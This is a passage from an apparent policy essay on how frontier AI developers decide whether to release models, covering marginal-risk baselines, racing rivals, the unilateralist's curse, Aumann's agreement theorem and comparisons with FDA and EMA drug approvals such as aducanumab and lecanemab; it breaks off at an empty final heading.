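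Neither promise covers a close race in which one company has weak safeguards. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are about to build such models in the same month, and one of the rivals can't make a strong argument for safety. Anthropic could go ahead without breaking either promise, because it has no lead and not all of its rivals have strong safeguards. It might still choose to wait. Amodei disclosed in his essay of 30 November 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. But outsiders no longer have a promise that it will wait when the pressure to release is greatest.

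### How small increases add up

Suppose each new model is allowed to add up to 20% to the existing risk. Each increase looks modest compared with the risk just before the release, but it raises the baseline for the next one. After *n* releases, the risk can reach 1.2ⁿ times its starting level. The table's middle column shows this growth from a starting level of 1. In the last column, each release adds 20% of the starting level instead.

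| Releases | Each adds 20% of the current risk | Each adds 20% of the starting risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 1.44 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 1.60 |
| 4 | 2.07 | 1.80 |
| 5 | 2.49 | 2.00 |
| 6 | 2.99 | 2.20 |
| 10 | 6.19 | 3.00 |

Ten releases multiply the risk about 6.2 times without any developer breaking the 20% rule. If the yearly chance of a disaster started at 1%, it would end at about 6.2%. The rule would allow the first release to add 0.2 percentage points and the tenth to add about 1.0, roughly five times as much. Five developers that each released two models a year would reach ten releases in twelve months.

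An absolute cap at twice the starting level would allow the first three releases and block the fourth, which would take the risk to 2.07 times that level. If each release added a fixed amount instead, the same cap would block the sixth. A fixed baseline would be stricter. If a developer had to keep the total within 20% of the starting level, only the first release would pass, because the second would raise it to 44% above that level. The ratchet comes from moving the baseline after each release, so a developer could avoid it by keeping the baseline fixed and still measure marginal risk.

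Nobody has shown that a typical release adds 20%, and some may add nothing. Defenders can also reduce the risk between releases, for example by patching the flaws that a new model finds. To cancel out a 20% increase, they would have to remove a sixth of the total risk after every release. The danger may not grow sixfold, but restricting how much risk each release adds doesn't cap the total.

Several works on AI risk describe the same pattern. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* calls it "risk creep". *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in risk. It especially opposes letting developers justify each open-weight model by comparing it with their previous one. A developer can't take back weights that people have already downloaded, so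 each release is permanent.

The Frontier Model Forum also argues that fixed baselines could hold back careful developers while others go ahead with weaker safeguards, and that a baseline set in 2023 does not reflect later changes in the threat unrelated to AI. A company required to stay near the 2023 level of risk might have to withhold a model even if the extra danger came entirely from other people's products.

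### When an equivalent model is already available

The best argument for measuring marginal risk is that withholding a model prevents little harm if attackers can already use an equivalent one. Suppose 100 criminals want help with cyberattacks, and a rival already sells an equally capable model with weaker filters. If 95 of them would use the rival's model instead, withholding the new one stops at most five, so counting all 100 attacks would overstate the harm caused by releasing it. Withholding it also deprives honest users of whatever the new model does better.

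Marginal risk is also easier to measure than absolute risk. A developer can give one group the new model and another the old tools, then compare the results. To estimate the absolute probability of a catastrophe, the developer has to work with rare events and very little data.

But a company that subtracts the harm attackers could do anyway should also subtract the good defenders could do anyway. If criminals can easily switch to a rival's model, so can hospitals and banks. The benefit is then only what the new model adds, such as a lower price or better performance. Comparing marginal risk with total benefits would make almost any imitation of an existing model look worth releasing.

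According to Williams and colleagues, misuse risk stays the same when a company lowers its safeguards to a rival's level only if attackers know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two together. The researchers consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. Attackers may stay with a well-known model because they don't realise that a less familiar one would help them more, and two models with different strengths may do more damage together than either could alone.

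The argument is weaker for accidents and loss of control. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, a second chatbot with the same fault will harm its own users. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%. The second model almost doubles the risk, even though an equivalent already existed.

A company also needs to know that its rival's model is equivalent. After the British institute's first results in the spring, Anthropic could have argued that GPT-5.5 was equivalent and already on general sale, so a general release of Mythos Preview would add little risk. That would probably have been a mistake, given later evidence that the version Anthropic supplied to its partners was much better at writing exploits. OpenAI could not have made the same argument about Mythos Preview in April, because that model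 was on limited release and most attackers had no access to it.

Comparing safeguards is even harder, because companies keep some of them secret and may judge their own more generously than a rival's. OpenAI's promise to confirm the facts rigorously is a sensible response to this problem, but its framework doesn't explain how it would get the information to do this.

### When every company looks at the others

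Rivals' decisions also depend on one another. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies take into account the models they expect from competitors when judging risk, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Suppose Alder and Birch have finished equivalent models. The expected harm is zero if neither company releases its model, $50 million if one does, and $55 million if both do. Each company accepts up to $10 million in expected harm.

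If each company expects the other to release, each counts only the last $5 million and both go ahead, having together counted $10 million of a $55 million danger. If each expects the other to hold back, each counts the full $50 million and neither releases. In both cases the expectations prove correct, so the companies can't use the calculation to choose between the two outcomes.

Anthropic's current definition of marginal risk analysis, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), refers to the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". In this example, "unavoidably" would be wrong, because the companies could avoid the danger if both waited.

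Williams and colleagues compare this reasoning to the case of a worker who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause cancer. Each mine owner could say that the worker would have become ill anyway, but some courts would still hold every owner liable. An AI company that lowers its safeguards might face a similar claim, and its earlier documents would show that it had recognised the danger.

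A company can avoid part of the problem by comparing its model only with those already on sale. Alder and Birch would then each have to count the full $50 million before the first release, and neither would go first. But if a third company with a higher limit released first, both could follow. The least cautious developer can therefore change the standard for everyone with one release.

Defenders of marginal risk can reply that the first company caused most of the harm, and that punishing its more careful rivals would not undo it. OpenAI's conditions also limit how far a company can weaken its safeguards in response to a rival. Suppose four companies have filters that stop 90% of harmful requests, and a fifth releases an equally capable model with filters that stop 50%. OpenAI's rule would require the others to stay above 50%. They could drop to 51%, letting through 49% of harmful requests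 instead of 10%, but only if they could also show that the overall risk did not meaningfully increase. They might be able to show this if nearly all attackers had already moved to the fifth company's model, but not if many had stayed.

Other industries compare new products with existing ones more strictly. A principle in European transport regulation, known by its French initials GAMAB, requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art, so a train maker can't use a competitor's bad accident record to justify weaker brakes. A similar rule for AI would compare each new model's safeguards with the best already in use, so one developer's careless release would no longer lower the standard for the others.

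## Why developers with the same facts can choose differently

Suppose Alder and Birch now agree about evidence, safeguards and baselines, and both believe that releasing their new models would carry a 3% chance of a particular disaster. They can still make opposite decisions, because they may disagree about how bad the disaster would be compared with the good the models would do.

### The decision rule

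Let *p* be the probability that a release leads to disaster, *L* the loss if it does, and *B* the benefit if it doesn't. If withholding the model counts as zero, the expected value of release is

(1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*,

which is positive when

*p* < *B*/(*B* + *L*).

The right-hand side is the developer's risk tolerance, the highest chance of disaster it will accept. It depends only on the ratio of *L* to *B*. Alder judges the loss from a disaster to be 99 times the benefit of a safe release, so its tolerance is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. Birch puts the loss at 19 times the benefit, so its tolerance is 1/(1 + 19), or 5%. At a 3% chance of disaster, Alder holds back because release is worth 0.97 − 0.03 × 99 = −2.0 units of benefit to it, while Birch releases because the value to it is 0.97 − 0.03 × 19 = +0.4.

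The dollar limits in the earlier example express the same idea, because a developer that follows this rule accepts an expected harm of *pL* as long as it doesn't exceed the expected benefit of (1 − *p*)*B*.

The rule can also explain why one developer chooses a limited release and another a general one. Suppose that offering the model only to vetted users would cut the chance of disaster to 0.2% but keep just 30% of the benefit. Limited release is then worth 0.998 × 0.3 − 0.002 × 99, or about +0.1, to Alder, so Alder prefers it to withholding the model. It is worth about +0.26 to Birch, but general release is worth +0.4, so Birch still prefers general release.

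Not everyone would accept a rule that trades one person's loss against another's gain. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that some ways of judging risk depend on fairness or on whether the people at risk have consented. Someone with such a view might oppose Birch's release even if they agreed with all of Birch's numbers.

### What changes the loss and the benefit

A company may leave out both harm and benefit that go to other people. If Alder expected to bear only a tenth of the loss and counted only that share, it would count 9.9 instead of 99, and its tolerance would rise from 1% to about 9%. But other people may also get much of the benefit. A hospital that avoids a cyberattack, for example, may gain far more than it paid for the model. If Alder also counted only a tenth of the benefit, its tolerance would be 0.1/(0.1 + 9.9), which is 1% again. A self-interested company is therefore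 too willing to take risks only if it leaves out a larger share of the harm than of the benefit. That seems likely for a disaster that could kill thousands of people who never used the model.

Liability can make a company count more of the harm. In September 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed a coordinated slowdown partly on the grounds that AI companies already face "significant liability", as Huamani (2026) reported in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*. Liability works best for moderate harms. A company worth $1 trillion could pay for only about a tenth of a $10 trillion disaster, even if a court held it fully responsible. Courts also usually require more than proof that a product helped cause the harm.

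Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made a similar argument about customers, claiming that "market forces are already there" and that new laws are unnecessary. Customers have reason to abandon a model that damages their own business, but less reason if it works well for them and helps a stranger attack someone else.

Investors may also push a company towards release, because a shareholder can lose no more than the price of the shares, however large the disaster. In its filing for its stock market flotation in October 2026, Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the filing had little about the risks to everyone else. The 69,800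 words are weak evidence of Anthropic's priorities, since companies write these filings to inform investors.

Investors' influence over a release also depends on who controls the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that Anthropic's founders will largely keep control through a special class of shares. After the company went public, Amodei promised not to give in to pressure from business or politicians, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026). Anthropic's pause in general releases is better evidence than his promise that the company will resist such pressure, because the pause presumably cost it sales.

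Developers also disagree about how much good their models will do. OpenAI's and Anthropic's leaders cite medical breakthroughs and faster scientific progress, but there is no agreed way to value these. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes how maritime regulators worked out an acceptable ratio of risk to benefit, using companies' revenue to measure benefit. Revenue would miss much of the value of a scientific discovery that anyone can use. If Alder decided its model's benefits were five times as large as it had thought, its tolerance would rise to 5/(5 + 99), or 4.8%, so it would release at 3%.

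### When a worse rival might lead

The rule so far assumes that a developer does no harm by holding back. Many people in the industry doubt this. According to The New Voice of Ukraine, the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic stress that China could overtake American companies if the United States refused to build very powerful AI. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will not slow down on its own.

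Suppose that if Alder holds back, a rival takes its place and causes the same disaster with probability *q*. Withholding is then worth −*qL* instead of zero, and Alder does better by releasing when

(1 − *p*)*B* + (*q* − *p*)*L* > 0.

With *p* at 3% and *q* at 2.5%, the left-hand side is 0.97 − 0.005 × 99, or about +0.5. Alder would now release the model, even though it still thinks disaster is 99 times as bad as the benefit is good.

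If Alder thinks the rival is as dangerous as itself, *q* equals *p* and the loss drops out of the decision. If it thinks the rival is more dangerous, a larger loss makes release look better. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a more elaborate model of a race to build artificial general intelligence. In that model, the people most worried about disaster have the strongest incentive to race if they also distrust their rivals' safety work. A planner who cared about everyone's welfare would still take the size of the loss into account.

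The argument holds only if Alder's release replaces the rival's. If the rival releases anyway and the two dangers are independent, Alder's release raises the chance of at least one disaster from 2.5% to 5.4% (1 − 0.97 × 0.975). Releasing is then worth about −1.9 to Alder compared with holding back. A developer that uses this argument should be able to explain how its own release will stop or delay a more dangerous one. It should also be wary of its own judgment, because believing that its rivals are reckless gives it a reason to do what is already profitable.

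### The unilateralist's curse

When several developers can each release a dangerous model, the one most willing to release it has the most influence on whether it comes out. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes this problem among people who all want what is best for everyone. One of its examples is Thomas Austin, who brought European rabbits to Australia in 1859 expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have introduced them and had not, but only one person had to misjudge the danger for the rabbits to be released.

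In their model, each of *N* people estimates the value of an action and acts if the estimate is positive. Each estimate is the true value plus a random error. Suppose releasing a certain kind of model has a true value of −1, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single developer has a 16% chance of mistakenly thinking that release is worthwhile. If five developers make independent estimates, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − 0.841⁵, or 58%. The group releases too often, even though nobody in it is selfish or unusually optimistic on average, because the highest estimate determines whether a release happens.

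If all five developers instead rely on one shared estimate, and it is as noisy as each of their own, the chance that anyone releases by mistake falls from 58% to 16%. But when the shared estimate leads to a mistaken release, all five developers release, so the average number of mistaken releases is 0.8 in both cases. Sharing the test therefore greatly reduces the average harm if the first release does nearly all the damage, but doesn't reduce it if each release adds its own damage.

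Pooling the results of separate tests works better than sharing one test. If the developers average five independent estimates, the standard deviation falls to 1/√5, or 0.45, and the chance of a mistaken release falls to about 1.3%. But averaging doesn't remove errors that all the tests share. Bostrom and colleagues similarly expect majority votes to reduce bias only when people's biases are at least partly independent.

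A developer can also allow for the unilateralist's curse without sharing anything. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that it should estimate the release's value as if every other developer had decided against it. In one of their examples, a person acting alone should act on any estimate above zero, but each person in a group of four should act only on an estimate above 1. Bidders at auctions may similarly bid less than they think an item is worth, because the winner is usually someone who overestimated its value.

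None of this removes differences in values. An earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) states the assumption that everyone shares a single measure of what is good, but Alder and Birch do not share one. If they use the same test and both estimate 3%, Birch learns nothing new about the danger from Alder's decision to hold back. Birch learns only that Alder tolerates less risk, so it has no reason to lower its estimate of the benefit.

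Birch might still defer to the group on moral grounds. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people can follow a group's decision while continuing to disagree with it, a policy they summarise as "comply in action, defy in thought".

The main objection to such deference, made in *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, is that unilateral action has historically done mostly good. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much progress came from people who defied the majority, though they suspect that successes are easier to remember than failures. Armstrong's *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) argues that society often benefits when individuals act on optimistic guesses, because later checks catch the bad ones. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should usually pass it on for further testing, even if there are signs of possible side effects.

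Armstrong thinks the curse is most serious for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and he puts future AI in all three categories. By this reasoning, the curse matters more for a model with downloadable weights than for one like Fable 5, which Anthropic could take offline.

### Five developers with one estimate

Even perfect agreement about the danger leaves a version of the curse that comes entirely from differences in tolerance. Suppose five developers have finished equivalent models and agree on the probability of disaster, *p*. Each has a tolerance that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10%, independently of the others, and releases if its tolerance is above *p*. The chance that one developer holds back is *p*/10%, so the chance that at least one of the five releases is

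1 − (*p*/10%)⁵.

At a shared estimate of 5%, the chance that at least one of the five developers releases is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%. At 8%, each developer has only a 20% chance of releasing, but the chance that at least one does is still 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The estimate has to reach about 9.8% before that chance falls below 10%.

On average, the most tolerant of the five developers has a tolerance of 8.3%, compared with 5% for the average developer. A tolerance of 8.3% corresponds to treating the possible loss as only 11 times as large as the benefit. If one release is enough to expose everyone to the danger, the public faces a risk that most of the developers might have refused to take.

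These figures depend on the developers' tolerances being independent, which is unlikely. Companies may share investors, face the same laws and hire from one another, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. The table compares independent tolerances with two alternatives. In the middle column, there is a 50% chance that all five developers have the same tolerance, and otherwise their tolerances are independent. In the last column, they always have the same tolerance.

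| Shared estimate of disaster | Independent tolerances | Half the time identical | Always identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 97% | 73% | 50% |
| 8% | 67% | 44% | 20% |
| 9.5% | 23% | 14% | 5% |

When developers have more similar tolerances for risk, a single outlier is less likely to release. But if one developer does release, the others are more likely to as well, so fewer cautious companies are left.

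Similarity between companies gives no protection if something makes them all less cautious. Suppose a boom in AI investment raises all five developers' risk tolerances by two percentage points, so that each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 2% and 12%. If the developers are independent and all estimate the risk at 8%, the chance that at least one releases rises from 67% to 92%.

The calculation also assumes that the developers decide independently. A law or an agreement could stop the most risk-tolerant company from acting alone. Without one, some companies may release because another already has, which would make releases by several companies more likely than the calculation implies.

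### Is the disagreement really about facts?

So far, everyone has agreed on *p*, but in practice developers have no agreed way to calculate it from test results. To get from a score to *p*, a developer needs further assumptions about attackers and the harm they could do, as in the earlier biology example. A model that takes over a simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts does not have a 30% chance of causing a disaster. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that the information is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how customers use them, and governments, which have intelligence about attackers and weaknesses in society.

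Two developers with the same values could choose differently because one thinks the chance of disaster is 2% and the other 5%. A gap this large would not be surprising, since specialists can disagree widely about the risks of AI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports that median forecasts of human extinction from AI are often around 5%, but in data from more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of disasters such as a permanent loss of human control. These estimates concern the arrival of superintelligence rather than the release of one model.

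Armstrong's argument about rare disasters supports this objection. When there is little data, people rely more on their own theories of how a disaster would happen, so their estimates differ more. Much of the disagreement between AI developers may well be about facts.

A release decision shows only that the developer's estimate of *p*, the chance of disaster, was below its tolerance. It doesn't show how much risk the developer would accept. A company that releases a model might estimate *p* at 3% and tolerate 5%, or estimate it at 0.5% and tolerate 1%. Outsiders could tell these cases apart if the company published both numbers, preferably stating its tolerance before it saw the test results.

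The same difficulty arises inside companies. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' debates over whether to release their most powerful models. Some insiders thought researchers could work out how to control these models. Others were unconvinced and wanted the companies to stop training new ones. That disagreement is at least partly about facts, but some employees also feared that executives would choose profits over safety, which is a concern about values. The report doesn't show how common each view was, but it suggests that access to a company's internal evidence doesn't guarantee agreement.

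### What common knowledge would settle

Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same priors (the probabilities they assign before seeing the evidence), and their current estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal. Something is common knowledge when both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

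Aumann gives the example of two people who start out treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely. Each tosses the coin once in private. One sees heads and estimates a 2/3 chance that the next toss will be heads, while the other sees tails and estimates 1/3. When they tell each other their estimates, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

Two people can know each other's probability estimates and still disagree. Aumann shows this with an example that applies equally well to two developers. Suppose a model is equally likely to be any of four types, and types 1 and 4 are dangerous. Alder's test shows only whether the model is one of the first two types or one of the last two. Birch's test shows only whether it is type 4. The model is actually type 1.

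Alder has narrowed the model down to types 1 and 2, so it estimates a 1/2 chance of danger. Birch has ruled out only type 4, so it estimates 1/3. Alder can work out Birch's estimate, because Birch would estimate 1/3 for either type 1 or type 2. Birch can work out Alder's, because Alder starts at 1/2 whatever the type. So they know each other's estimates and still disagree. The estimates are not common knowledge, though, because Birch can't rule out type 3, and if the model were type 3, Alder couldn't tell whether Birch's estimate was 1/3 or 1.

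Alder and Birch can reach agreement by announcing their estimates in turn. Birch announces 1/3, which rules out type 4. Alder has already ruled out type 4, so it repeats its estimate of 1/2. If the model were type 3, Alder's test would have left Alder unsure between types 3 and 4, and it would have lowered its estimate to 0 after Birch's announcement. Birch can therefore rule out type 3 and also moves to 1/2.

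AI developers would find this much harder. They have to trust each other's announcements, but a company that wants to release a model has a reason to announce a low risk estimate. They also need to have the same priors, which Bostrom and colleagues call a problematic assumption. Aumann notes that people who respect each other may still suspect each other of systematic bias. He credits the psychologist Amos Tversky with suggesting that people may disregard unpleasant information. A developer with a lot of money at stake might do this without noticing.

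Sharing the underlying evidence helps with some of these problems. In the coin example, someone could estimate 2/3 after seeing one head in one toss or three heads in four, and the second estimate deserves more weight. Developers that exchanged their test data and assumptions about attackers, rather than only their estimates, could see why those estimates differed.

But agreeing on an estimate doesn't make it right. Two developers that start with the same mistaken theory of how attackers behave can satisfy every condition of the theorem and agree on a number that is far too low.

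Agreeing on *p* also doesn't settle what to do. A related principle covers decisions as well as beliefs, but Aumann and Hart's *Agreeing on Decisions* states it only for "like-minded" decision-makers, roughly those who would make the same choice if they had the same information. Alder and Birch don't meet that condition, because even if both knew that the chance of disaster was 3%, Alder would hold its model back from the public and Birch would release it.

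## What drug regulators show about shared evidence and separate verdicts

Alder and Birch are invented, and real AI developers publish too little for anyone to count how often they reach opposite decisions on the same evidence. Decisions about new drugs are better documented. A company that wants to sell a new drug in both the United States and the European Union applies separately to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency (EMA). The two agencies often judge the same clinical trials and publish their reasons, so researchers can compare their decisions.

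### How often the agencies agree

*A Comparison of EMA and FDA Decisions for New Drug Marketing Applications 2014–2016* (Kashoki et al., 2020), written by officials from the two agencies, examined 107 applications. The EMA reports that the agencies made the same decision on more than 90% of them. Most of the disagreements were temporary. *EMA and FDA Historically Agree on Just About Every New Drug Approval* (Brennan, 2019) reports that the FDA at first turned down eight drugs that the EMA approved, but later approved all eight. The agencies ended up disagreeing about only two drugs, so they agreed on 105 of the 107, or 98%.

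The agencies disagreed most often because they drew different conclusions about whether a drug worked. The second most common reason was that they had received different data. Companies often applied to the FDA first, so the EMA sometimes saw extra trials or longer follow-up. Most of the FDA's later approvals came after the company sent it data that the EMA had already seen in its first review.

Agreement is easier to reach when most applications succeed. If two agencies each approved 95% of applications at random, they would agree 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time. The actual agencies did not agree by luck, since their reviewers raised very similar scientific questions about the same applications. But the overall agreement rate is weak evidence of how they handle difficult cases.

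Salcher-Konrad, Naci and Davis (2020), in *Approval of Cancer Drugs With Uncertain Therapeutic Value*, compared FDA and EMA decisions on 21 uses of cancer drugs that at least one of the two agencies had approved only through its early route. The FDA calls this route accelerated approval, and the EMA calls it conditional marketing authorisation. Both routes let a company sell a drug on preliminary evidence if it carries out further studies. For 17 of the 21 uses, the agencies relied on the same main trials. Even so, in five cases only one agency approved the drug, and in 12 others one agency gave regular approval while the other gave only early approval.

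This sample exaggerates the disagreement because it leaves out every drug that both agencies approved in the regular way. Legally, the EMA can give conditional approval to a new drug but not to a new use of an existing one, which could account for four of the 12 mismatches but not the other eight.

One of those eight involved ponatinib, a leukaemia drug. The EMA gave it regular approval after a trial with no comparison group. The FDA saw a possible safety problem in the same trial and required a randomised one. The company had to stop the randomised trial early because patients on ponatinib had more adverse events. Ponatinib temporarily left the US market and returned for a narrower group of patients. The EMA reviewed the new results and concluded that the benefits still outweighed the risks.

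The FDA compared its decisions on generic drug applications with the EMA's and found that the two agencies reached the same outcome 95% of the time. They agreed less often on requests for special status, which gives promising drugs extra support during development. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, describes a study in which the agencies disagreed on 58 of about 151 such requests, usually because they interpreted the same data differently or had different policies.

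| What the agencies had to decide | Applications | Same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to approve a generic drug | not given | 95% |
| Whether to approve a new medicine | 107 | over 90% at first, 98% in the end |
| Whether to approve a cancer drug on incomplete evidence | 21 | 76% |
| Whether an early-stage drug deserves special status | about 151 | 62% |

The samples come from different years and the researchers chose them in different ways, so the exact gaps mean little. The order is still what one would expect, because checking whether a copy matches an existing drug is a narrow question with established tests, while deciding whether an early-stage drug is promising takes far more judgment.

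### Aducanumab: is a cleaner brain scan enough?

Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, sold as Aduhelm, is an antibody that clears amyloid beta, a protein that forms plaques in patients' brains. Biogen tested it in two large trials. The drug slowed patients' decline compared with a placebo in one trial, but the other missed its main goal. It clearly reduced plaque in both.

In November 2020, the FDA asked its outside advisers whether the successful trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten voted no and one was uncertain, according to Dunn (2021), *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer’s disease*. Dunn, who ran the FDA's neuroscience office, had told the meeting that the agency was "not using the amyloid as a surrogate for efficacy", RAPS reported. A surrogate is a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. Here, that would mean using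 the amount of amyloid plaque in place of memory and daily functioning.

In June 2021, the FDA approved the drug based on that surrogate. Accelerated approval requires substantial evidence that a drug affects a surrogate, and the effect must be "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. Cavazzoni acknowledged in *FDA's Decision to Approve New Treatment for Alzheimer's Disease* that the data left "residual uncertainties regarding clinical benefit". But the FDA concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks, stressed how urgently patients needed treatments, and required Biogen to run another trial after approval.

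Six months later, the EMA recommended refusal. Its *Refusal of the marketing authorisation for Aduhelm (aducanumab)* (2021) accepts that the drug reduces amyloid but finds no established link between that effect and clinical improvement. The EMA considered the trial results conflicting. It was also concerned that some patients' brain scans suggested swelling or bleeding, and doubted that doctors could properly monitor and manage this in ordinary practice. Biogen withdrew its European application in April 2022, according to ADI's *EMA refuses marketing authorisation application for Aduhelm*. PharmaVoice reports that the drug left the US market in early 2024.

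Although the agencies reached different verdicts, both accepted that aducanumab removed plaque, and neither was willing to approve it based on the one successful trial. They disagreed about the standard of proof, specifically whether removing plaque was good enough evidence of a benefit.

American law made approval easier by letting the FDA rely on a surrogate measure that was only reasonably likely to predict a benefit. But the law doesn't fully explain why the two agencies decided differently, because the EMA also has an early approval route. That route requires the benefits to outweigh the risks, and the agencies disagreed about whether they did. The FDA could also have refused the drug under its own rules. Its advisers had rejected the clinical evidence, and it approved the drug only after asking a different question about the same data.

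### Lecanemab: how much harm is a small benefit worth?

Lecanemab, another antibody against amyloid, had stronger evidence. *CHMP Gives Positive Opinion for Lecanemab Following Re-Examination of Data* (Meglio, 2024) reports that its main trial, with 1,795 patients, met its primary and secondary goals. The FDA gave the drug accelerated approval in January 2023 and regular approval that July, after concluding that the trial had confirmed a clinical benefit. It put a prominent warning about brain swelling and bleeding on the label but did not exclude the patients at highest risk.

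The EMA considered the same trial and refused the drug in July 2024. The trial used a dementia scale from 0 to 18, on which higher scores mean greater impairment. Over 18 months, the average score rose by 1.21 points among patients on lecanemab and by 1.66 among those on placebo (EMA, 2024). The 0.45-point difference amounts to 27% less decline, or 2.5% of the whole scale. The EMA called this difference small and decided that it did not outweigh the side effects. Most cases of swelling or bleeding caused no symptoms, but some were serious.

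The manufacturer, Eisai, asked the EMA to reconsider. It proposed to exclude from treatment people with two copies of the ApoE4 gene, who face the highest risk of swelling and bleeding. It ran no new trial, but reanalysed the existing results without the 274 participants in that group.

| | All patients | Patients with one or no copy of ApoE4 |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in score on lecanemab | 1.21 | 1.22 |
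| Rise in score on placebo | 1.66 | 1.75 |
| Difference | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Brain swelling on lecanemab | 12.6% | 8.9% |
| Small brain bleeds on lecanemab | 16.9% | 12.9% |

In the narrower group, 1.3% of patients on placebo had swelling and 6.8% had small bleeds. For every 1,000 people treated, lecanemab would therefore add about 76 cases of swelling and 61 cases of small bleeds, with some people having both. In November 2024, the EMA judged this acceptable under certain conditions. Patients must have brain scans before treatment and before their fifth, seventh and fourteenth doses. Eisai must supply the drug through a controlled access programme and study its safety. Alzheimer Europe (2024) notes that the EMA also excluded people who take anticoagulants. The European Commission, which makes the binding decision, authorised the drug in April 2025.

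Both agencies had a trial that showed slower decline with lecanemab. They differed over how much harm such a modest effect could justify, which is mainly a matter of risk tolerance. The EMA then changed its verdict after a fairly small change in the numbers, so the drug was probably close to the agency's limit for acceptable risk from the start. The EMA reduced the risk by restricting who could have the drug, which is similar to limiting the release of an AI model.

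### What the common rules cover

The agencies can judge the same trials partly because companies follow common rules when they run them. Regulators and drug companies from the United States, Europe and Japan founded what is now the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) in 1990. Its guidelines cover how to conduct a trial, protect participants, analyse the data and report side effects. They also set a common format for four of the five parts of the dossier, the file of evidence a company submits. The fifth part contains each region's own paperwork. The ICH is still adding guidelines, including a recent one that standardises drug safety studies that use data from everyday medical care (Citeline, *PDUFA V 'Program' First-Cycle Approval Rates Significantly Higher For All Applications*).

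One ICH guideline covers how a company should present its argument that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, but it does not prescribe a method for weighing them. The FDA has its own framework for that. No ICH rule sets how many cases of brain swelling would be acceptable in return for a 0.45-point benefit on a dementia scale. Neither agency applies a single numerical limit to all drugs, as some nuclear regulators do to reactors.

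Common rules don't guarantee identical evidence either. Kim, Urushihara and colleagues (2026), in *FDA first to global follow-on*, studied 36 cancer drugs that the FDA was the first to approve through its early route. The EMA later approved 28 of them, measuring benefit in the same way as the FDA but often considering a broader group of patients or using results from a later date. The AI equivalent would be two institutes running the same test on different checkpoints of a model.

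### What explains the agreement

The EMA's head of human medicines evaluation, Zaide Frias, attributes the high rate of agreement to greater dialogue and cooperation since 2003. The agencies have joint working groups on subjects such as cancer, rare diseases and medicines for children. Her explanation is plausible, but it can't be tested on Kashoki and colleagues' sample, which has no similar pair of agencies that work without contact. The EMA's announcement says more cautiously that the groups "may be contributing" to alignment, and notes that they are "not forums for shared decision-making".

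Formal joint advice can explain little of the agencies' agreement on special status, because only one of the 42 requests that both granted had involved such advice. Informal contact may have mattered more.

Much of the agreement probably arises before either agency sees an application. Companies abandon many drugs that do badly in trials, and they design the remaining trials to satisfy both agencies. American and European law also set similar requirements, above all good evidence that a drug works and is acceptably safe. A drug that reaches the application stage with clear results would probably win approval from two competent regulators even if they had never spoken to each other.

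More contact between the agencies has not made their decisions agree in every area. *Discordance in orphan drug approvals* (Ding, Hopkins and Martin, 2026) reports a growing gap between American and European approvals of drugs for rare diseases. Part of the gap consists of drugs that the EMA authorised without the special status for rare diseases, so the gap doesn't always reflect a disagreement about whether patients should have the drug.

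Common methods and regular contact seem to help most when a disagreement comes from missing data, as it did in most of the FDA's eight reversals, and less when both agencies have the data and interpret it differently. The FDA had already published its reasons when the EMA considered aducanumab, and the EMA still disagreed.

Neither the EMA nor the FDA is always more permissive. The EMA approved ataluren, a treatment for muscular dystrophy, without conclusive evidence that it worked, while the FDA did not approve it. Later trials failed to confirm a benefit, according to *The challenges of access to innovative medicines with limited evidence*, and the EMA eventually recommended against renewing the approval.

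### How far the comparison applies to AI

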